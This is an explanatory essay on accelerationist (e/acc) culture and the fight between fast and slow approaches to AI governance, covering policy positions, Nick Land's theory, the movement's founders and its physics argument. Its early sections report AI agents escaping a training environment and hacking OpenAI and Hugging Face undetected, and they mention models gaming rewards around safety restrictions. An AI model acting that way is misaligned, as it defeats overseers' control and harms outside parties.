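# Accelerationist culture and the conflict between slow and fast approaches to AI governance

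## What do the fast and slow camps disagree about?

In the American debate over artificial intelligence (AI), accelerationism is the view that companies should develop and deploy the technology as fast as possible and under few legal limits. Supporters of its best-known online form, effective accelerationism or e/acc, see faster technological growth as a moral aim. Opponents of accelerationism want to slow, license, pause or partly ban AI until its developers can control the risks better. Accelerationists call these opponents "doomers" or "decels" (from "decelerate"). No single name satisfies all of them, but "precautionary advocates" is more neutral.

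Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are AI models among the most capable of their time. The two developers at the center of it are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Developers increasingly run these models as agents, which are given a goal, work through the steps on a computer with little supervision, and can start further agents to help. The journalist Jesse Singal explained in autumn 2026, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, that many programmers now supervise agents instead of writing programs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that AI already produces most of the code at the major AI companies. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, an unreleased research version of Claude helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann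 hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems, and both companies' in-house models are reportedly far more capable than their public ones.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is hard partly because developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. A more capable model is also better at earning the reward in ways nobody wanted, such as by getting around a safety restriction. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of a training environment meant to keep them apart, worked out how to coordinate, and then hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Singal writes that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face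 told it.

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Part of the dispute is whether the idea makes sense. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence is not one quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people and on to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans. Pinker's objection is a good argument against an all-knowing machine, but a much weaker one against a machine that merely outperforms people at most office and laboratory work. The policy dispute would arise even if only the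 second kind of machine were possible.

### Speed and strictness

How fast companies should develop AI and how strict the law should be are separate questions, though people often conflate them. Those who want faster development tend to dislike regulation, but one answer doesn't determine the other, and there is a real example of every combination.

President Trump wants fast AI development and light regulation. On September 29, 2026, he gathered the heads of the largest AI and technology companies to adopt the White House Accord on Superintelligence, in which they pledged internal controls and voluntary outside audits. He turned down the industry-wide slowdown that OpenAI and Anthropic had favored, according to Townhall's admiring column *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026). Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, combines speed with strict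 law. In *The End of the AI Binary* (2026), he wants companies to spread AI widely and quickly, and Congress to make government vetting of the most capable models mandatory before release. Senator Bernie Sanders wants slower AI and stricter law. He calls for an immediate pause until scientists have set clear safety rules, then a permanent ban on superintelligence, as reported in Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026).

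Examples of companies slowing down without a legal requirement are easier to find than campaigns for that approach. Alyssa Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI set that standard itself and decided whether the model met it.

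That example also shows that "fast" can refer to research or to releases. OpenAI delayed a release, which is not the same as delaying research. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, made the same distinction when he endorsed a slower pace. He said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Whether delaying releases would satisfy a precautionary advocate depends on whether the danger arises before or after release. The July agents did their damage from inside a training environment, before any release.

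One person can also want different speeds for different things. Amodei wants mandatory tests for new frontier models, but he also wants regulators to take much less than the typical seven or eight years to approve medicines that AI helps discover. He worries that slow agencies will delay AI's benefits but not its risks.

The disagreement about law often depends more on people's views of government than on their views of AI. *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024) divides Washington into regulation optimists and regulation skeptics, and notes that many of the optimists are also enthusiastic about the technology. Its best example is a British parliamentary report on language models that cited both the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen thinks AI will save the world, and the Open Markets Institute, an antitrust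 group deeply suspicious of corporate power. Both had warned of regulatory capture, in which big companies would use talk of AI risk to get rules that protected them from competitors, so the charge is not unique to accelerationists.

### From no new law to a ban

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wants almost no AI-specific law. He would let experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and would aim laws at particular abuses, according to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*.

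Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants one national standard in place of differing state rules. The White House asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard in March 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The standard would replace state rules through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Under "floor" preemption, stricter state laws survive. A single standard could also be strict. Kate Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that, at a December panel with Schruers, the privacy advocate Alan Butler argued that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them nationally.

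Transparency rules let companies build and release what they like but require them to disclose what they are doing. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill that would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. White House officials opposed even this, calling the bill "unfixable," according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state senate.

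Audits and licensing go further. An audit rule requires an outside examiner to inspect a developer and report, while a licensing rule bars the release of a model until an authority agrees. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is mostly of the audit kind. It would require independent audits and incident reports, and it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Amodei's June proposal, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, is closer to licensing. Qualified third parties would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government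 could block the release of a model that failed.

Pacing means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Amodei (2026) took this position in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within days. People can change position within this range, as Amodei has. His company backed transparency laws in 2025, he called for mandatory testing in June 2026, and three months later he called for a limit on speed as well, while keeping his earlier demands.

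The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group whose president is Nate Soares, wants an international halt. According to a hostile account, The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, MIRI has drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would bring AI chips into declared facilities, monitor their use and restrict some kinds of research.

A bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Unlike a pause, which temporarily stops a wide range of work, a ban permanently stops one kind of system and may leave the rest alone, so its effect depends heavily on how that system is defined. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, the bill's criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured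 computer systems without authorization, and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. These criteria are much easier to meet than being better than humans at nearly everything, and the July agents had arguably met some of them already.

### Two default rules and one hard case

Many of these positions depend on a choice about what to do when nobody yet knows how much harm a technology will cause. The precautionary principle is the rule that serious possible harm justifies restraint before anyone has proved the harm. Permissionless innovation is the opposite rule, that new technology should go ahead by default and the law should correct harm after it appears. Thierer, in *Permissionless Innovation*, the main statement of that rule, argues that making innovators seek approval first leads to fewer services, worse goods, higher prices and slower growth. Gilad Rosner and Vian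 Bakir, who studied the dispute for a white paper described in Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, object that opponents of precaution misrepresent it as hatred of machines.

Both rules are vaguer than they sound. According to Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), precaution has many versions and does not specify when to act or how to weigh the downsides of acting, and neither side has a widely shared definition of technological harm.

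One example of the disagreement, from spring 2026, is whether Anthropic should have released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and whether OpenAI should have released GPT-5.5. Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that an attacker with little skill could use either model to carry out extensive cyberattacks.

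Someone who reasons from permissionless innovation starts by presuming that a model that can find software flaws should be released. Software owners can use it to find and fix their own flaws first, and breaking into computers is already a crime. On this view, anyone who wants to stop the release has to show that the threat is real and imminent, and has to account for the flaws that would stay unfixed because defenders didn't have the model.

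Someone who reasons from precaution opposes releasing a new capability until the developer shows that the likely victims can cope. The condition of American infrastructure was a problem for the fast camp's view. Frazier cites an estimate that private owners hold between 50 and 85 percent of American critical infrastructure, depending on the sector, and that many run old systems that no vendor still supports. Finding a flaw does not help a hospital that cannot patch it. But precaution sets no end date for the waiting, and a rival developer may reach the same capability in the meantime.

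In this case, careful versions of the two rules lead to similar decisions. Thierer's default has an exception for concrete, near-term threats, and the British test results look very much like evidence of one. Both companies withheld the models from the general public. The two camps still disagree about who should decide, and about who must prove what when the evidence is weaker. It also matters whether a mistake can be reversed. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) people have already downloaded, so a policy of correcting harm afterwards offers much less protection in that case.

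### Why two camps are too few

In May 2026, Frazier declared that the usual division between accelerationists and doomers no longer held. Until then, he argued, one side had wanted to deploy even very capable models rapidly and the other had wanted extensive testing first, with the Trump administration firmly in favor of speed. After the results on Mythos and GPT-5.5, the White House began to consider reviewing models before release, and Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, talked of a process like the one for approving drugs. Frazier concluded that the choice had always been false, because a person can expect enormous gains from AI and still not want to give everyone a powerful hacking tool while hospitals are defenseless.

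This reasoning seems logically right, but it did less well as a forecast. By mid-September, *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published by eNCA, was describing "warring camps" with a cautious middle, and at the end of the month Trump chose voluntary pledges over a slowdown. The disagreement had shifted more than it had disappeared, from whether to test models before release in the spring to whether to slow down building them in the autumn.

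The people involved are harder to sort into two camps. AFP describes Amodei as the leader of the industry's doomers. Yet in November Soares and Max Tegmark, who organized a well-known 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, signed a statement condemning Anthropic. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's standard of care is still "woefully inadequate" and that the company is itself racing toward superintelligence. An accelerationist would put Amodei and Mowshowitz on the same side, but they disagree about whether Anthropic should be in the race at all.

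Others fit neither camp. Researchers in AI ethics, such as Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google, want companies held to account for biased systems, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Some in that field regard talk of extinction as a distraction, roughly as accelerationists do, but draw the opposite conclusion about regulation. Trump's coalition does not divide into the two camps either. Jason Hausenloy (2025) found three factions trying to influence the White House: accelerationist investors and companies, security officials preoccupied with China, and a populist right that distrusts Silicon Valley. Some China hawks wanted to speed America up, while others wanted to hold China back.

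Some of the largest players hold both views. The Internet Governance Project (2026) describes two stories that have driven policy, one in which AI may escape human control, which calls for cooperation with China, and one in which America must win a race against China. In September, Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, appeared at the same Washington conference. Both want to slow AI development, but Sanders would do so through a treaty with China, while Bannon would cut China off from American AI altogether.

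## Where did accelerationism come from, and how did it become a Silicon Valley identity?

The word "accelerationism" is older than the dispute over AI. It appeared in Roger Zelazny's science fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967), where the rulers of a distant planet pose as gods and keep advanced technology to themselves, and the "Accelerationists" want to share it with everyone. The British theorist Benjamin Noys gave the word its modern sense in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), where he used it to name a tendency on the left that he opposed. He applied it to French philosophers who, after the revolt of May 1968, had wondered whether the way out of capitalism was to push it further instead of resisting it. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (Noys, 2025), he still counts himself a critic of the movement.

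Accelerationists usually trace their origins to a passage in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari asked whether the revolutionary path might lie in the opposite direction, and borrowed Nietzsche's phrase "accelerate the process." In their theory, capitalism dissolves the customs that fix what things are for, a process they called deterritorialization. Food and sex, for instance, were once tied to sustenance and marriage, but become goods for sale. Capitalism then draws new boundaries by giving everything an owner and a price, so the process never finishes. They speculated that the process might go much further. Karl Marx had made a blunter version of the argument in 1848, favoring free trade because it would sharpen class conflict and bring revolution sooner.

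### Nick Land's theory of capital

Nick Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998, made this speculation much stranger. In the 1990s he and the philosopher Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a collective that mixed French theory with cyberpunk novels, electronic dance music and the occult. At one conference Land lay on the floor croaking into a microphone while a colleague played jungle records.

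Land kept the French account of capitalism but gave up the hope that it would lead to something better for people. His central thesis is that capital is a self-reinforcing process that humans do not direct. He drew on cybernetics, the study of feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback to correct any departure from a set temperature. Positive feedback amplifies each change, and Land thinks capital works this way. A firm that buys better machines earns more, spends the earnings on still better machines, and forces its competitors to follow or close. Prices carry information between millions of strangers, so the market solves problems that no participant understands. People take part for their own reasons, but only what enlarges the process survives. In his view, governments and moral codes provide negative feedback, which can delay the process but not change its outcome. He expects it to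 end in a technological singularity, when AI surpasses humans and no longer depends on them.

Land does not mean this as a warning. Californian transhumanists also expected machines to replace us, but they mostly imagined wiser, more spiritual successors. Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip* contrasts their worship of intelligence with what it takes to be Land's hatred of the human condition, and calls the result a "modish death-wish."

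He also coined the word hyperstition, from "hyper" and "superstition," for an idea that makes itself real by circulating. For example, investors who come to believe that thinking machines are inevitable might fund the laboratories that build them. The concept helps explain why anyone would write manifestos for a process that needs no help, since a manifesto can be part of that process. But this explanation weakens the original thesis, because if some ideas can speed the process up by persuading investors, others could slow it down by persuading legislators.

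Mark Fisher, a former student who admired Land, thought Land had misread Deleuze and Guattari on capitalism. In Fisher's account of their model, capitalism keeps rebuilding old boundaries as well as destroying them, so food banks exist alongside iPhones. Competition also explains very well why one firm cannot stop alone, but it does not show that nobody can stop. Governments write the property and company law that markets depend on, and they have ended profitable trades before, including the trade in chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

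Land suffered a breakdown in the early 2000s and later moved to Shanghai. He reappeared as a theorist of neoreaction, a movement against democracy and equality.

### The left version

A 2011 anthology of Land's writing revived interest in him, partly among people who wanted his enthusiasm for technology without his politics. In 2013, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published an accelerationist manifesto arguing that capitalism had stagnated and that the left should take over its technology and infrastructure to build what comes next. They cited Lenin's view that socialism is inconceivable without large-scale capitalist engineering, and attacked the left's attachment to community, nature and limits, which they called folk politics. Automation was central to their program because they believed machines could free people from work if someone other than shareholders decided how to use them. Unlike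 Land, who thought nobody could direct the process, they wanted the public to direct it.

Noys thinks this movement did not last because it never examined technology critically, and instead replaced the left's fear of machines with an equally unreflective love of them. He writes that what remains of the movement is more sober.

Far-right extremists also use the word "accelerationism" for violence meant to hasten the collapse of society and the creation of a white ethnostate. That usage is unrelated to the speed of AI development, and the accelerationists in the AI dispute do not share the extremists' aims.

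### Four accounts on Twitter

By the time Silicon Valley took up accelerationism, its followers on Twitter had already split into "left/acc," "right/acc" and "u/acc" (for "unconditional"), according to Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*. Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc," came later. It grew out of late-night audio conversations on Twitter Spaces among engineers and others who had started talking early in the Covid pandemic. One founder recalled an audience of five or ten people, perhaps twenty, at three or four in the morning.

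Four pseudonymous Twitter users helped found effective accelerationism: Beff Jezos, Bayeslord, swarthy and creatine_cycle. On May 31, 2022, creatine_cycle tweeted about having "just invented a new philosophy with the boys," and swarthy replied with the name. The same day, swarthy published a ten-point definition on the newsletter site Substack. Beff Jezos and Bayeslord followed in July with a longer set of principles. Jezos, whose pseudonym plays on the name of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, became the best known of the four. He is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

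The name mocks effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Many of its members prioritize catastrophic risk from AI. In early 2023 the founders explained themselves to Marc Andreessen in a public conversation, which a volunteer transcribed (diyhpl.us, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023). Verdon said that EA was popular and they had "decided to troll them a bit." Bayeslord described a more serious worry. He had read a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on what it would take to stabilize a civilization that kept inventing catastrophic technologies, and he took it as a recommendation for global surveillance and world government. (Bostrom described what safety would require if his hypothesis were true, which falls short of recommending it.) Bayeslord had also watched Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and EA donor,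 gain political influence.

Mother Jones fairly describes e/acc as a repudiation of the movement that the disgraced Bankman-Fried backed, but this can suggest that e/acc came after the disgrace. The movement was still on the rise when e/acc's founders began attacking it. Its disgrace came after Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022, six months after e/acc began.

Verdon also had a more personal motive. In *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova reports that he left a large technology company after three years, disgusted with the life there, sold his car, moved in with his parents and borrowed money to start a company. He believed such firms made talented engineers ashamed of their work. "Let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes," he recalled thinking.

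### What e/acc kept of Land

Some of e/acc's borrowing from Land is explicit. In July 2022, Beff's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* called capitalism a form of intelligence and credited Land with the same idea. Beff described companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, which markets direct to those most useful to civilization. He also adopted the "technocapital singularity" as the destination. Swarthy's earlier post described technology and market forces as a single power that "cannot be stopped," and borrowed Land's vocabulary of deterritorialization.

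The founders dropped Land's indifference to whether acceleration is good. They think it benefits civilization, and they want to preserve "the light of consciousness," a phrase from a 2018 tweet by Elon Musk. They based the theory on thermodynamics instead of French philosophy. Beff's notes do not repeat Land's case against democracy.

The founding text of e/acc also restores human choice to the doctrine, which makes it more attractive but less consistent. Six points after declaring the force unstoppable, swarthy wrote in capital letters that humans have agency right now and can affect what happens. Both claims can be true if people control the timing but not the outcome. But swarthy also wrote that whoever first controls AI will have immense power over the future of consciousness, and that advancing technology makes it easier to extinguish all conscious life nearby. A reader could accept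 those two points and end up arguing for precaution. The text contains more concern about danger than the movement's later reputation suggests.

Part of Land's thought survived in e/acc, though the movement's cheerful tone makes it easy to miss. Beff's notes state that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, and that intelligence will have to move to other materials to reach the stars. He called himself a post-humanist. In October 2022, one Twitter user complained that an e/acc supporter had described the idea to him as letting the robots win, murder us and explore the galaxy without us. Others saw an older Californian tradition in e/acc. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, an adherent wrote that e/acc was really about everything the extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists, used to discuss on their mailing lists, from mind uploading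 to space expansion.

Many who adopted the label held a much simpler view. In the 2023 conversation, Andreessen told the founders that he was not sure he was a full effective accelerationist and offered his own view for approval. He argued that stagnation had been the main problem since the 1970s, and that the world needed more technology and growth because slow growth wastes human welfare and turns politics into a fight over who gets what. His account did not mention entropy or successor species, but Verdon replied, "Nailed it." Srnicek and Williams had also started from stagnation, though they wanted to replace capitalism rather than speed it up as Andreessen did.

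This helps settle a disagreement between two of e/acc's critics. Xenogothic, a writer on accelerationist theory, dismissed e/acc in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) as market optimism rebranded for the age of AI. Noys sees it as a real continuation of right-wing accelerationism, with ideas borrowed from Land and science fiction. Noys is closer to the truth about the founding posts, but Xenogothic's description suits Andreessen's version, which is probably the one most investors had in mind.

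### The label and its users

People joined by adding "e/acc" to their display names or profiles. Andreessen did so, as did Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator. Asparouhova also lists Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former state official, among those whose attention the movement had caught. Michelle Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, counted at least seven variants of the label by late 2023, and the musician Grimes had suggested "aligned acceleration" that March. One Twitter user called such labels "pronouns for tech people." Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory, compared them to naming one's university in a profile. Thelot said they let people in technology present their work as part of something good and point to a common enemy.

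The approved identity was the "builder," someone who starts companies or makes difficult things, as opposed to the "wagie," who collects a salary at a big firm. Asparouhova attributes the appeal to the public backlash against technology companies after the 2016 election, which left many of their employees ashamed or defensive. Her essay is sympathetic to e/acc and relies on interviews, tweets and anecdotes. But it explains why so many people who did not work on AI took up the label, which the AI debate alone cannot explain.

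Accelerationists called their opponents "safetycels" and "hall monitors" as well as "doomers" and "decels." These insults lumped together people with little in common, including AI safety researchers, regulators, advocates of lower economic growth and cautious corporate employees. They also hid some agreement between the two sides. Bayeslord wrote that he never again wanted to see a tweet claiming that e/acc opposed work on alignment, which he considered valuable "reliability engineering." He objected to "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry."

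The founders were vague partly by design. Bayeslord told Andreessen that they had published only bare principles, instead of 50,000-word rebuttals of their critics, and that this left less to attack. He said they first did this because they were busy, but it worked. The vagueness also let Land enthusiasts and venture capitalists who wanted less regulation share a label without finding out how much they disagreed.

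Verdon saw memes as a way to change what gets built. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, he argues that memes are "upstream of capital and technology" because culture influences what people buy and vote for, and that a better future therefore requires deliberately engineering culture. This is very close to using hyperstition as a marketing strategy.

On December 1, 2023, Forbes identified Verdon as the person behind the Jezos persona against his will. Forbes said this was in the public interest, and forensic analysts at the University of Colorado Denver confirmed that the two voices matched. Verdon told Forbes that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that algorithms amplified his persona's intensity. He had a reasonable case for privacy, because he had adopted the pseudonym to speak freely about an employer. But by then he was leading a public policy campaign while running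 Extropic, a startup that designs chips for AI and announced $14.1 million in funding the same month. Readers had good reason to want to know that he stood to gain from faster AI.

He kept speaking publicly after he was named. At the end of the month he appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast, where he defended billionaires' influence as a kind of "proof-of-stake voting," Fortune (2023) reported. The term refers to cryptocurrency systems in which people who hold more coins have more say.

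### The OpenAI board crisis

The movement had received its widest publicity two weeks before Forbes's article, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit whose declared duty was to humanity, not to investors. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. Within five days, Altman was chief executive again and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

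Many onlookers saw a battle between EA, which had tried to stop a company from moving too fast, and e/acc, which had won. Two of the departing directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to EA. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dates e/acc's entry into the mainstream to this episode, and dismisses both philosophies as thin cover for the industry's usual impulses.

The evidence for this reading is limited. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board, and in March 2024 OpenAI reported the firm's conclusion that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion and published only a summary of the review. But Toner, who had the opposite interest, also described a problem of honesty. She said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information and that the board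 had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also accused him of misinforming the board about the company's safety processes, but that is a complaint about oversight, which a director could make without having a view on how fast AI should be developed.

Altman was also an odd champion for e/acc. In spring 2023 he had told the Senate that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent harm, and leaders of his company had signed a statement warning of extinction from AI. Loyalty and money explain the employees' revolt at least as well as any philosophy of progress does. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that the crisis put at risk.

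### What studies of technology leaders' language have found

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) tried to measure how far such ideas had reached the people who run the industry. He began with 19 executives and investors who have power over how AI is funded and built, and collected 32 essays, opinion articles and book chapters of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017. He then kept two texts each from the seven writers who had engaged most with the subject, including Altman, Andreessen, Amodei and Google's Sundar Pichai.

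Pérez-Urbina coded individual sentences for signs of what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology's superiority at solving social problems. These signs include claims that technology drives progress and promises of utopia. He also coded how each writer handled worries about AI. He counted the codes per 1,000 words, gave each a weight of one or two, and added them into a "pro" score and an "anti" score. A text's adherence to the doctrine is its pro score minus its anti score. Its balance is the smaller score divided by the sum of both, and runs from 0 for a one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one. A text with a pro score of 10 and an anti score of 5 would have an adherence of 5 and a balance of about 0.33.

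The typical text leaned moderately toward the doctrine, but scores varied widely. Both of Andreessen's texts were extreme and one-sided, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on safety policy were strongly opposed to the doctrine. Ten of the 14 texts described a near-utopian future and claimed that technology drives progress. In 13, the writer acknowledged risks and then moved to justify, manage or resolve them in a way that favored technology. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* acknowledged no risks. Five of the seven writers scored higher in their later text, and the most extreme scores in both directions came after the release of ChatGPT.

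The evidence that leaders differ is convincing, but the evidence that they shifted over time is much weaker, because the study compares only two texts per person and Pérez-Urbina preferred texts of different types. Pichai's pair is a 2020 newspaper article on why AI needs regulation and a 2025 piece for a summit about innovation, so some of the change may come from the occasion. Pérez-Urbina cautions against reading such differences as changes of conviction. The scoring also counts a refutation of a worry as support for the doctrine, whether or not the refutation is correct. The study leaves out podcasts and tweets, which excludes Musk and the medium in which e/acc mostly exists.

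*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps: Andreessen's manifesto, a problem statement by MIRI (the group that wants an international halt), and the research philosophy of DAIR (Timnit Gebru's institute). It examines what future each text imagines, who gains and loses in it, what role science plays, and how much humans can change. The paper finds that the visions differ sharply but are all deterministic, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy.

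That conclusion stretches the meaning of "deterministic". "This will happen unless we act" is a conditional forecast, and anyone who calls for a treaty evidently thinks people can still choose. Land's theory is deterministic in a much stronger sense. The comparison is more useful for showing that Andreessen praises the freedom of individual entrepreneurs but allows only one route to prosperity. It covers only one text per camp, so it cannot show how many accelerationists agree with him, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call their work a snapshot.

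### From the 2024 election to 2026

After Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2024, some technology figures connected his victory to effective accelerationism (e/acc). Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, invoked it by name. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, welcomed the prospect of less red tape without invoking the philosophy. Deregulation had been popular among investors long before 2022, so their support for Trump is poor evidence that e/acc changed their views.

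In late 2025, Noys wrote that fewer and fewer people claimed accelerationism as a position, with e/acc and the violent far right as the main exceptions. RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* (May 2026) described e/acc as having gained traction among Silicon Valley technologists and the new right. Land, who has expressed support for e/acc, first met the neoreactionary writer Curtis Yarvin in San Francisco in February 2026.

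The movement's size is hard to estimate because anyone can add the label to a profile or remove it, and the numbers people cite measure attention more than membership. Verdon had about 67,100 followers in late 2023, but critics and journalists follow him too, and many people who favor faster AI have never used the label. The widely shared e/acc jokes of 2022 drew around 200 likes each. A list of famous adopters shows influence rather than size, since a small group can be influential if its members control a lot of money.

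The movement's politics are equally hard to measure. An informal Twitter poll reported in The New Atlantis's Winter 2024 issue found effective accelerationists split about evenly between left and right, and Verdon declared at the time that the left-right culture war was over. In November 2026 he posted that the Democratic Party was allying with "Islamo-Communists" to destroy the United States. Either his views have changed or he has become more open about them, but neither his posts nor a self-selected poll can show the politics of most people who use the label.

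## What are the arguments for speed, and do they hold?

The founders of effective accelerationism base their case for speed on physics, while Marc Andreessen bases his mainly on economics. Either argument could be wrong without weakening the other, but the economic one is considerably stronger.

### The argument from physics

Beff's notes of July 2022 give the physics argument in its fullest form. They are a quick list of points, so the steps take some reconstruction:

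1. Matter that keeps receiving energy tends to settle into arrangements that capture more of it and turn more of it into waste heat.
2. Living things are such arrangements, and so are companies, states and markets.
3. Nature therefore tends toward civilizations that use more energy and have more intelligence.
4. People ought to speed this up.

Free energy is energy that can do work, such as lifting a weight or building a cell. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements would look the same from outside. It rises when free energy dissipates, which means it turns into heat and spreads through the surroundings. Beff's argument starts from the theory of "dissipative adaptation" that the physicist Jeremy England developed at MIT. Beff interprets it to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more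 entropy. In this view, organisms reproduce because more copies consume more energy, intelligence helps them find resources, and capitalism helps a civilization do the same.

The exponential comes from a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Suppose a machine pulls open a folded molecule in water, and later runs the same pull backwards so that the molecule folds again. In its best-known form, the relation is:

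P_F(W) / P_R(−W) = exp[(W − ΔF) / kT]

W is the work the machine does on the molecule. P_F(W) is the probability that pulling the molecule open takes that much work, and P_R(−W) is the probability that the reverse run gives the same amount back. ΔF is the free energy of the open state minus that of the folded state. T is the water's temperature in kelvin, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Any work beyond ΔF is lost as heat. If the machine loses 10 kT, the right-hand side is e to the power of 10, so the forward run is about 22,000 times as likely to take that much work as the reverse run is to give it back.

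Experiments on single molecules agree well with this relation. It can explain why nobody sees a broken egg reassemble itself, because it compares a process with its own reverse. But it does not compare two different futures, such as a planet with forests and one without.

Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) tried to make that second comparison in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, the paper behind Beff's claim. They started from a version of Crooks's relation for individual paths and divided the expression for one outcome, II, by the expression for another, III. After several simplifying assumptions, and with slightly simplified notation, their result is:

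ln[p(II) / p(III)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln r + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

The left side is the logarithm of how many times likelier II is than III. On the right, each Δ means the value for II minus the value for III. Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements belong to the outcome. The term r is the chance that the system returns to its starting point in the same amount of time, which is low when high energy barriers stand in the way. Ψ is the average heat given off, in units of kT, and Φ corrects for how much that heat varies from run to run.

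Only the Ψ term favors dissipation, and only if the other terms stay equal. Suppose outcome II gives off 5 units more heat than III, but high barriers make its ln r lower by 6. The total is then −1, so II is only about 37 percent as likely as III, even though it dissipates more. Perunov and colleagues acknowledged a related difficulty. Using the formula requires the reversal probabilities, which in general means knowing the rate of every possible transition, and someone who knows all those rates might as well simulate the whole system.

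Beff's notes leave out the condition "all else being equal," which the claim depends on. They also cite a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem," which treats three related but separate results as one. Physicists have not settled how far England's idea applies. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) calls the idea's link to actual physical systems "still somewhat controversial," and *The world beyond physics* (2022) praises the idea's elegance but leaves open whether it describes real living things.

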